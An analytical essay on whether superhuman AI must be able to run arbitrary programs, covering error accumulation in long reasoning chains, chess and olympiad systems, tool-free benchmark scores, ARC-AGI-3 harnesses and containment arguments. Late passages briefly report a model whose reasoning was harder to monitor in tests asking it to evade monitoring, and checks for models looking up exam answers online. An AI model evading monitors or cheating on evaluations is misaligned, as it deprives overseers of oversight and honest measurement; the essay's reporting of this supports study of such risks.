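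Their team, which included Manuel Cebrian, a co-author of the containment paper, also tested whether output limits explained the failures. They asked Gemini for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. Gemini still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without reaching the goal.

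### How small errors add up

A model can fail most attempts at a long task even if it rarely gets an individual step wrong. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and no error can be undone, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. A model that makes 99% of its moves correctly would finish the 255 moves of the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi only about 8% of the time.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) turned this into a formula for the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, which is ln 0.5 / ln *p*, where *p* is the accuracy per step. This gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 690 at 99.9% and 6,900 at 99.99%. An improvement that would hardly show up in a test of single steps therefore lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

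One experiment measures execution on its own by giving models a dictionary of common words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If *grape* is 14 and *chair* is −30, the total goes from 0 to 14 to −16. The model doesn't have to plan or know anything that isn't in the prompt.

Nearly all the models in the first test got the first step right almost every time. But without a chain of thought, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy on the total within 15 turns. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, so the simple formula's estimates were too high.

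The researchers found two causes of the decline in accuracy by editing the record of earlier turns. When the record contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that long inputs themselves reduce accuracy. When they inserted errors, accuracy fell further. A model becomes more likely to make new mistakes when the record contains its own earlier ones, perhaps because training teaches it to continue a text the way it began.

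Models trained to reason in a long chain of thought didn't have this second problem. They could also carry out many more steps in a single answer:

| Model | Steps in one answer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without a chain of thought | fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | more than 100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | more than 2,100 |

DeepSeek-R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to reason, so the first two rows are consistent with the theory that written steps add computing power. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

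The Tower of Hanoi results may have a similar explanation. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a version with ten disks, labelled in random order so that a model can't rely on a memorised solution. The prompt gives a rule for choosing which disk to move, based on the position of the last 1 when the move's number is written in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve that the paper's error model predicts when small random errors accumulate. This suggests that the models fail because they execute the steps unreliably, rather than because they stop understanding the task.

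But a constant error rate doesn't explain all of Shojaee and colleagues' results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, although the individual moves are no harder. Something about the larger puzzle made the model less reliable from the start.

The broadest test on models from 2026 comes from Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*. They gave 15 openly released models short arithmetic programs such as this one:

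```
S1 = x
S2 = y
S3 = S1 + S2
S4 = S3 - S2
S5 = S4 / S2
S6 = S5 * S3
S7 = S6 - S4
return S7
```

For x = 6 and y = 2, the values from S3 on are 8, 6, 3, 24 and 18, so the answer is 18. The test had 55,000 examples of 5 to 95 steps each. Average accuracy fell from 63% for the shortest programs to 20% for the longest. It fell by a further 24 percentage points when steps could use values from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the most recent ones.

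Part of this decline comes from harder arithmetic rather than from trouble following steps. Long chains of multiplication produced numbers larger than 10¹⁹⁰, and the models scored about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. But as programs got longer, the models also left out more steps, and the share of responses that contained any readable answer fell by about 25 points. The models almost never corrected a wrong first answer.

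The models' results also varied widely around these averages. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and a few did badly even on the shortest programs. Panda and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, which may do much better. Their programs also had no loops or conditional jumps, so the test covers only the simplest kind of program.

### A million steps without an error

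Engineers can make an unreliable component reliable by checking its work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that applies this approach to language models. MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

MAKER sends a language model a separate request for every move. Each request contains only what the model needs for that move, so old errors and irrelevant text can't build up. The software asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other answer. It also throws away responses with warning signs such as incorrect formatting, because badly formatted responses are more likely to contain a wrong move.

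If each answer is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ), where *k* is the lead in votes needed to win. If *p* is 99%, the whole run has practically no chance of success without voting. A lead of three votes gives about one error per million moves, and the run succeeds about a third of the time. A lead of four reduces errors to about one per hundred million moves, and the run succeeds about 99% of the time.

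Voting picks the wrong answer if the model makes the same mistake most of the time. It also requires someone to divide the task into small steps beforehand, which Meyerson and colleagues assume has been done. This is easy for the Tower of Hanoi and for any computer program, which already consists of small steps, but much harder for writing a legal contract.

Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without special training in reasoning were good enough for the task. Most of the reliability comes from ordinary software, which stores the position of the disks, counts the votes and determines when to request the next move. The language model acts like the circuits in a processor that carry out a single instruction. Running programs this way takes far more computation than running them directly on a processor, but the result shows that the error rates of individual models don't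 put a fixed limit on what a system built from them can execute.

### Representing, learning and running a program

The theorems about transformers concern whether some choice of weights would make a transformer run a given program. They don't show that training will find those weights. The MicroPy experiment shows that training can produce an interpreter when the training data consists only of program runs. Even a model that has learned a procedure may fail to carry it out for enough steps, as Claude did when it solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi but failed on larger ones.

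CSER's literal claim is about the first of these abilities, universality in principle. Gemini 1.5 Pro had this ability in 2024, given a suitable prompt and unlimited storage for its string, but it was not better than people at all the tasks they routinely face. Universality is therefore much easier to reach than superhuman ability, and a developer would have to avoid it deliberately. This does not show that a superhuman system needs universality.

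Unreliable execution doesn't provide much safety either. A model that averages one error every hundred steps can still run most twenty-step programs correctly, and a harmful program may be shorter than that. Errors also make a system harder to predict. HaltHarm, the program in the containment proof, runs another program and opens the dam only if that program stops. A language model working through HaltHarm by hand might lose its place and open the dam anyway, even if someone had proved that the other program never stops.

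## Superhuman performance with and without running code

Many existing AI systems outperform people at something without an interpreter, as we would expect if superhuman AI can manage without one. How strongly they support CSER's claim depends on how broad their abilities are, and on whether they have no interpreter at all or were only tested without one.

### Systems that do one task

Chess gives the clearest examples. A conventional chess engine searches through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own answers to those, then picks the move that leads to the best positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to play without searching. Given a position and a legal move, the network estimates in a single pass how good the move is. A few lines of ordinary code repeat this for each legal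 move and play the one with the highest estimate. The network learned by imitating the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional engine that had done the searching beforehand.

The network reached a rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess in blitz chess, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes this as grandmaster level. The network would beat nearly everyone who plays chess, but it may not be better than the best grandmasters. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a similar network called BT4, from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero. BT4 has 15 layers and always receives 64 inputs, one for each square of the board. The paper also describes BT4 as grandmaster level without search, and reports that it won all five games against a player rated above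 2100. Those games are weak evidence of grandmaster strength, because grandmasters usually have ratings of 2500 or more.

Search makes such networks much stronger. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between programs, in which Leela's value network (the part that judges positions) earned a rating of 2418 on its own. With 400 simulations before each move, Leela's rating was 2858. A 440-point gap means the stronger version should score about 93% in games between the two.

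AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind system described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), also combines a network with search. It started with random parameters and learned by playing against itself. To choose a move, it plays out simulated games from the current position, using the network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. After four hours of training, it outperformed the chess program Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any person. At Go, it took eight hours to outperform the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

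AlphaZero's search is a loop, but it can't run arbitrary programs. It repeats one fixed routine on board positions until it runs out of time or simulations. A user can enter any chess position, but the position can't contain instructions for AlphaZero to follow, and AlphaZero can only output a move. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, is similarly restricted. It passes the sequence through a fixed stack of layers a few times and outputs coordinates. Nobody can predict these shapes by hand, and finding one in the laboratory can take months.

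These systems show that a machine can beat people at a hard task without being able to run arbitrary programs. Pocket calculators had already shown this for an easy task. To support CSER's claim about every task people routinely face, someone would have to build a specialised system for each task, or a single system with the same restriction that could do them all. The general systems that exist are language models, which were built in neither of these ways and are often worse at the specialised tasks. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) reported that no language model was known to have reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words.

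### Olympiad mathematics in ordinary language

The best-known results from general models working without tools are in mathematics. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), pre-university students write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. About 8% of contestants win gold medals.

Two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which software can check every step of a proof. The computation then took two to three days. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 points a year later, within the students' time limit. It read the problems and wrote its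 proofs in ordinary language. It could explore several lines of reasoning in parallel, and its developers had given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints.

OpenAI announced a gold-level result on the same problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as writing that the model had "no tools or internet". Willison writes that Gemini worked under the same conditions. The IMO's graders confirmed that Google's proofs were correct, but they didn't examine the system that produced them. Outsiders therefore have only the companies' word that neither model ran code.

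In 2026 several AI systems scored the full 42 points, which only seven of the 666 human contestants managed, but at least one of these systems used tools. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports perfect scores for systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, but does not say whether either could use tools. According to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, Xiaohongshu's system used a special harness that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. These tools may not have included a code interpreter.

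Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is a better example. MindStudio's *Claude Opus 5 benchmarks explained* reports that it scored 42 with no harness and no external tools, and could write up to 256,000 tokens. This is second-hand evidence, because MindStudio, which sells AI software, is relaying a method that others reported. Machine Heart's *100k‑Token Natural‑Language Reasoning Enables a 30B‑A3B Model to Reach Olympiad Gold Level* describes a much smaller model from the Shanghai AI Lab, with 30 billion parameters, that reached gold level in mathematics and physics contests without external tools. It wrote a solution, looked for mistakes and revised it over several rounds, all in ordinary language.

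Access to tools doesn't guarantee a good score either. In *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, the software company Cline ran several models on the 2026 problems in an agent harness that let them call tools. GLM 5.2 scored 21 points, and a small Qwen model scored 16, the same as the median human contestant.

These results show that a general model can reason at a very high level without an interpreter, but an olympiad is a favourable test for models without tools. Its problems are meant for students with pens and paper, so its setters avoid long calculations. Most answers are proofs, and a program that tests the first million cases doesn't prove a statement about all whole numbers. Full marks also show only that a model is as good as the best students on six problems, not that it is better.

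AI systems have contributed to mathematics that nobody had managed before. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. The announcement doesn't say whether Astra ran code while working on the problem, so the result doesn't help settle how much an interpreter matters.

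### The same model with and without tools

A more direct approach is to test the same model with and without tools. Developers often do this with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. The scores below are the developers' own, taken from R&D World (2026), the software company Vellum and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

| Model | Date | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
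|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | by June 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | August 2026 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | by June 2026 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |

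Every model did better with tools, but "tools" covers much more than a code interpreter. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, lists web search, web page fetching, code execution and tool calls from within a program. The model could also use up to three million tokens, with the harness condensing its context every 50,000 tokens. DeepSeek did not specify which tools its model had.

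Search probably accounts for much of the gain, because many of the questions turn on obscure facts that a model can find with a search engine but not with a code interpreter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the exam under "Agentic search". Anthropic also has to block websites that discuss the exam, so that a model can't look up the answers. For Mythos Preview, another model read all the transcripts for signs that it had done so, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong. The effect of code alone is therefore probably smaller than the gains in the table, but nobody can work out its size from these scores.

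The gains tend to be smaller for models that do well without tools. Stronger models may remember more facts and make fewer calculation errors, so they need to look things up or run a program less often. Search and code may also not help with many of the questions these models still get wrong without tools. Differences between the companies' tools may explain part of the pattern too, since the two largest gains belong to the only two models in the table that Anthropic didn't make.

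On this exam, Fable 5.1 without tools scored higher than Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model did with tools. Opus 4.8 was only about three months older, so a company that removed its model's interpreter might lose only a few months of progress on questions like these. It would lose far more on work that is mostly calculation.

FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. On its hardest tier, OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder notes that Epoch tested all the models it compares with one standard harness. These scores don't show how much running code helps, because neither source gives a score without tools for comparison. To isolate the effect of code, a tester would have to switch only the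 interpreter on and off and keep everything else the same, including search and the token limit.

### A problem that suits a program

The Collatz rule, which halves even numbers and triples odd ones before adding 1, shows why an interpreter can matter so much on some problems and so little on others. Suppose someone asks which starting number below a million takes the most steps to reach 1. There is no known formula for the answer, but a short program can try every number:

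```
most = 0
for each start from 1 to 999,999:
    n = start
    steps = 0
    while n is not 1:
        if n is even: n = n / 2
        otherwise:    n = 3n + 1
        steps = steps + 1
    if steps > most:
        most = steps
        winner = start
```

Among starting numbers below one million, 837,799 takes the most steps to reach 1 under the Collatz rule, at 524. A program that checks them all applies the rule about 131 million times, which a laptop can do within a minute or so.

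A language model could carry out the same procedure in its chain of thought. Even if it needed only one token per step and wrote 100 tokens a second, this would take about 15 days, and the text would be far longer than any current model can read back. The model would also make mistakes, whereas a processor does the arithmetic exactly. Even a model that got 99.99% of the steps right would make about 13,000 mistakes, and any one of them could make the later steps for that number wrong.

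An interpreter also makes it easier to check the work. Before trusting its program, the model can run it on 27 and see whether it returns the right answer, 111. If the program mistakenly started counting at 1 instead of 0, it would return 112, and the mistake would be obvious. A model that can't run its code would have to find the mistake by rereading it.

A clever idea can sometimes replace a long loop. To add the whole numbers from 1 to a million, a program can perform a million additions. A person or a model can instead pair 1 with 1,000,000, 2 with 999,999 and so on, which gives 500,000 pairs that each add up to 1,000,001, for a total of 500,000,500,000. Solving Olympiad problems takes ideas like this, so a model does only slightly worse on them without an interpreter, but nobody has found such an idea for the Collatz question.

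Stopping the calculation for each starting number after 1,000 steps would not change the answer, so the weak form of CSER's claim, which includes a step budget, allows this program. The strong form allows it only if engineers have installed a Collatz routine in advance.

### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 results

One model recently got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the organisation ARC Prize, and the difference had nothing to do with a code interpreter. Players receive no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, and players score higher the fewer actions they take compared with people.

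In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for Astra with two harnesses. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
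| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ in what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context-management features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, they condense the earlier part instead of discarding it, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

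OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

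Memory made more difference to Astra than thinking time did. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The article also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

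Neither harness let Astra run the code it wrote. OpenAI describes the official harness as having no tools, and says it changed only the two memory settings. On 96% of levels, Astra at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. The human players were about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. This is good evidence that a general model can outperform ordinary people at learning new games without running code, though ARC Prize stresses that the games are simpler and more predictable than the real world.

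The result gives less support to CSER's literal claim that superhuman AI need not be universal in principle. A universal machine needs a reliable working memory that can grow, and the Provider Adapter brings a language model closer to having one. Astra also used its notes much as an interpreter uses memory. In one game it recorded "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn and the player's position, load and direction. In another it listed, in order, the changes to make to the game's mechanisms. ARC Prize calls this a shorthand and not a full programming language, but a model that keeps such a record and updates it by fixed rules is following a procedure.

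ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which lets it run code in a sandbox isolated from other systems. Astra wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize doesn't give a score for this harness, so the experiment doesn't show how much the code helped. Any improvement on 99.9% would have been tiny, but code might have made more difference with the Standard harness. ARC Prize notes that the human players had no interpreter or scratch pad, so comparing them with Astra in this setting would be unfair.

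### Work that consists of running code

In some jobs, running code is part of the task. A software engineer fixing a fault usually runs the program to reproduce it, changes the code and runs the tests again. Developers measure this ability with benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench, in which a model works at a computer's command line, so testing a model without letting it execute anything would make little sense. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 57.9% on version 4.0 and 64.6% on a version for scientific work, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% and 22.4%.

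A model can write code without running it. Many programming problems are short enough for an expert to solve on paper, and a strong model will often get them right first time. But programmers don't work without running their code on large systems, where the effect of a change can depend on thousands of files and on other people's software.

This is a difficulty for the strong form of CSER's claim, because programming is a task that people routinely face. CSER's supporters could reply that the AI could send each patch to a human engineer, who would run the tests and report the results. The AI would then have no interpreter, but it and the engineer together would still depend on one. The arrangement would also be slow. If the AI needed 200 test runs to find a fault and the engineer spent five minutes on each, the runs alone would take more than 16 hours.

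An AI that left programming to people or to separate systems would not meet CSER's standard of being better than people at all the tasks they routinely face, though it would be extremely useful if it surpassed them at everything else.

### What a test without tools leaves in place

A model tested without tools has no interpreter, but it can still execute procedures in its chain of thought. Claude Opus 5 reportedly had up to 256,000 tokens to work with on its olympiad proofs, enough for many small steps. Its perfect score suggests that a general model can match the best young mathematicians without a tool for running code, but it doesn't show that a model could do so without being computationally universal in principle.

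Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of a model's success comes from following procedures step by step. With the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the harness preserves. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. It attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. A model that writes a short solution might have found an idea that made the calculation unnecessary, or it might have done more of the calculation inside its layers, where nobody can read it.

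Training complicates the comparison further, because a model tested without tools keeps whatever it learned from code and from using tools. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 both describe the training data as a mix of public material from the internet, other datasets and text generated by other models. The internet contains a lot of code, and neither description says that Anthropic left it out. OpenAI writes that it trains its models to think before they reply or call a tool.

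To find out how much that learning matters, researchers could train two general models that differ only in their exposure to code. One would learn from programs and the results of running them, and the other would see neither. Both would then get the same problems, without tools. None of the scores for general models above comes from a comparison like this. AlphaZero's network learned without seeing any code, since it trained entirely on games against itself, but it learned only how to play those games.

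## Whether general ability brings program execution with it

CSER's claim that superhuman AI could do without arbitrary subroutines rests on the premise that the problems people face and care about are not arbitrary. This is plainly true if it means only that people's problems are a small part of all possible problems. But a system could do without an interpreter only if engineers could also foresee those problems well enough to build a routine for each, and that doesn't follow. English sentences, for example, are a tiny part of all possible strings of words, yet nobody could write out in advance everything people will say tomorrow.

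No machine can do every task that anyone could pose, so calling a system general requires specifying which tasks it must do. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that the substance of the claim then lies in that choice of tasks. A superhuman system therefore needs an interpreter only if one of its tasks requires one. CSER's standard was the tasks people routinely face, which include following instructions they have never seen before.

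### A card game with new rules

People routinely learn new procedures and follow them. For example, a new employee learns how the office handles refunds, and a family reads the rules of a board game and plays it the same evening. A system better than people at everything they routinely do would also have to learn and follow new procedures, including ones that had just been invented.

Suppose a child invents a game for one player, with a pile of red, blue and green cards:

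1. Look at the top card, then throw away that card and the one beneath it.
2. If the top card was red, add a blue card and then a green card to the bottom of the pile. If it was blue, add one red card. If it was green, add three red cards.
3. Repeat until only one card is left.

With three red cards, the game starts like this:

| Round | Top card | Added at the bottom | Pile afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
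| 1 | red | blue, green | red, blue, green |
| 2 | red | blue, green | green, blue, green |
| 3 | green | red, red, red | green, red, red, red |
| 4 | green | red, red, red | red, red, red, red, red |

The pile later becomes eight reds, then four, two and one, and the game ends after 24 rounds. Another child could play it correctly knowing only the rules.

Engineers could not have installed a routine for this game, because the game didn't exist when they built the system. They also couldn't cover every game of this kind with separate routines. If each of the three colours can add up to three cards, there are 64,000 possible sets of rules, and with ten colours and up to five cards, there are more than 10⁵⁰. The practical design is a single mechanism that reads and carries out whatever rules it receives, which makes it an interpreter for these games.

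John Cocke and Marvin Minsky proved in 1964 that games of this form, with enough colours and the right rules, can imitate any Turing machine. A player that could follow every such set of rules, given unlimited cards and time, could therefore run any program, even if its makers had wanted only something that was good at learning card games.

The same point applies to programming. If a system surpassed programmers at working out what other people's code does, the unfamiliar rules it followed would be programs. Language models still make mistakes when they carry out long procedures, but a system better than people at this work would have to make fewer mistakes than people do.

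### How much execution the game requires

With 27 red cards instead of three, the pile grows to 4,616 cards and the game lasts 40,656 rounds. At five seconds a round, a person would need more than 56 hours to finish. The number of red cards follows the Collatz rule, with each tripling and the halving after it combined into one change, so nobody has proved that the game ends for every starting pile.

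No sensible person would keep playing the game forever. A system that stopped after a million rounds and reported that the game was unfinished would already outdo any human player. The instruction-following argument therefore requires only an interpreter with a step limit, so it doesn't count against the weak form of CSER's claim. It does count heavily against the strong form, which rules out any general interpreter.

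The argument also doesn't require an AI to run every program it is given. If a person refused to play a game whose rules involve burning the cards, we wouldn't think them less able to follow rules.

A supporter of the strong form could reply that a clever system can get the result without carrying out the rules. For example, someone who recognises the Collatz rule can go straight from five reds to eight without touching a card. But the system would have to find a new shortcut for each new game, and some games may not have one. A system that always gave the right result for the first thousand rounds of any game would effectively be an interpreter with a step limit.

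A better reply is that people working by hand lose their place or their patience after a few hundred steps, so a machine could beat them with very little computation. This is true of people with pencil and paper, but an accountant with a laptop routinely gets results that take billions of steps, and a system that had to beat her at her job would need something comparable to the laptop. The size of the interpreter that a superhuman system needs therefore depends heavily on whether the people in the comparison have computers, which CSER's researchers don't specify.

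### Claims that generality requires universality

Some writers hold that general intelligence requires more than bounded or partial program execution. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay arguing that making advanced AI safe will be extremely hard, treats general intelligence, like Turing-completeness, as something a system either has or lacks. It claims that human intelligence is Turing-complete because people can model any mathematical object, with pen and paper if necessary, and that any generally capable agent would need the same ability.

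The argument is that the world is far too big to fit inside a mind, so an agent has to summarise it at several levels. The rules that describe particles are little use for describing a market. Because the agent can't know in advance what kind of rules the next level will follow, it must be able to model anything.

This is a good reason to want a system that can take up new kinds of model, but a weaker reason to want one that can run any model without limit, because people who use a model of a market or an epidemic want a forecast by some date. A fixed limit on memory makes the halting problem decidable for a real machine, which matters a great deal to anyone relying on the containment proof, yet the essay describes limits on memory and processing as merely quantitative.

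The essay also denies that language models are generally intelligent. In its example, a model told that the made-up word *vulpnftj* equals −1 can work out that 3 + *vulpnftj* is 2. The essay suggests that the model has something like a list of variables, with blank spaces for names and values, so it adapts only in ways that training has prepared. But a Python interpreter also keeps a list of names and values, which it fills in using routines its makers prepared, and this lets it run programs that nobody has written yet. A system that adapts only in prepared ways may therefore still be able to follow any procedure.

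Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues wrote in the 2025 preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* that any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, "must be computationally universal". They contrast such systems with ones restricted to Presburger arithmetic, which covers statements about adding whole numbers but not multiplying them, such as that every whole number is either some number added to itself or one more than that. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a procedure can decide whether any such statement is true. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that systems restricted to this arithmetic are predictable, but hold that they can't express enough for general intelligence.

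That is probably right about Presburger arithmetic, but it leaves out the systems between Presburger arithmetic and a universal machine. LOOP programs, for example, can multiply, take powers and find prime numbers, and they always halt. So even if Presburger arithmetic is too weak, it doesn't follow that a universal machine is necessary.

The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in April 2026, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, is more cautious, calling the required expressiveness "presumably necessary" for AGI and superintelligence. Its proof that nobody can fully control such systems starts from that assumption. In its experiments, language models debate ethical questions while some try to change the others' positions, so they provide no evidence about whether general ability requires universality. Gumbau Mezquita, who wrote on whether anyone can verify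 general AI, included Turing-completeness in his definition of it. The card game gives a better argument than any of these because it starts from something people do, but it supports only bounded execution.

### Why general-purpose chips displaced special circuits

Superhuman AI might be universal even if it doesn't have to be. In *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, Liron Shapira compares the development of AI to the history of electronics. In 1976 the arcade game Breakout ran on a circuit board designed only for that game. Manufacturers later abandoned such circuits almost everywhere, even in simple products. A modern microwave oven contains a chip that could run any program, and an installed program makes it work as a microwave. Shapira points out that an electric toothbrush now has the same basic structure as the computer that guided Apollo spacecraft to the Moon.

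One chip design can serve thousands of products, and changing a program is usually easier than redesigning a circuit. Shapira expects AI to develop in the same way, towards what he calls "goal-complete" systems, which accept any goal and choose actions that effectively bring it about.

The history is good evidence of what manufacturers find convenient but weaker evidence of what their products need, because a countdown timer doesn't need a universal chip. If the comparison holds, CSER could be right that superhuman AI needn't be universal, and companies could still make it universal because that was cheaper. A microwave oven also shows how tightly a general machine can be restricted. Its chip is universal in principle, but the owner can't load another program, so the oven isn't equipped to run code.

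One of the essay's readers objected on the basis of the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready showed in 1997 that no search method does better than blind search when averaged over all possible functions that someone might want to maximise. The reader concluded that being effective at any goal is not a meaningful standard, since most possible goals are arbitrary arrangements of atoms and people care about only a tiny subset. Others answered that the theorem has little bearing on AI, because the goals that come up in our world are not a random sample of all possible goals. This answer is reasonable, but it is also CSER's premise, so those who expect general machines to win share CSER's assumption that people's problems are not arbitrary.

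A computer engineer objected that general chips succeeded because logic gates are cheap and very reliable. A microwave oven can run thousands of unnecessary steps because practically none of them fail, but current AI is unreliable, so adding generality could add failures. For some products, he had chosen a simple microcontroller over a five-dollar computer that ran a full operating system. Shapira replied that software is often easier to get right than a complicated circuit and can monitor and correct itself.

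The engineer's example supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. A microcontroller is also a general-purpose chip, so his choice reduced the amount of software but not the range of programs the machine could run. Special circuits are still better when one calculation matters enough, which is why Bitcoin miners buy chips that only compute the function mining requires.

The engineer's other objection concerned authority, meaning what the machine can do unchecked. He described a water heater whose heating element is switched on and off by a microcontroller. The designer didn't fully trust the microcontroller and added a thermal fuse, which cuts the power if the element overheats, whatever program the chip is running. He expects engineers to treat AI similarly, for example by bolting a robotic arm to a fixed mount so that it can't reach anyone. Such safeguards don't make the machine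 less general. A system can be able to run any program and still have very little power to do harm, like the interpreter that could only switch on a green lamp.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposes a different route to broad ability, using a large collection of AI services that each perform one kind of task. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, summarises a service as something that delivers "bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time".

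Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translation service might know a great deal about history, chemistry and engineering, but it would use that knowledge only to translate, and would stop when the translation was done. If the text contained a computer program or an order to transfer money, the service would translate it without running the program or transferring the money. Larger services would call on smaller ones. An aircraft design service, for example, might use others for aerodynamics and for talking to the customer.

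The strong form of CSER's claim needs a system such as a collection of translators and designers with no interpreter among them. A fixed collection couldn't handle the child's new card game, but Drexler doesn't propose a fixed one. He writes that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he treats that development as a service too. In his January 2019 workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he writes, "Automated service development is general intelligence".

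Suppose the collection has no service for card games. A development service reads the child's rules and writes a small program that plays the game, and another part of the collection runs it. The same two steps would work for any program that someone described. The collection as a whole is therefore a general program executor, since it takes the description of a procedure and returns the result of carrying it out, although no single service in it needs to be one.

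If each service has a time limit and the collection can create only a limited number of services per request, the collection is an interpreter with a step limit. If it automatically replaces each service that times out with one that has a longer limit, it becomes universal, like any interpreter that automatically extends its step limit.

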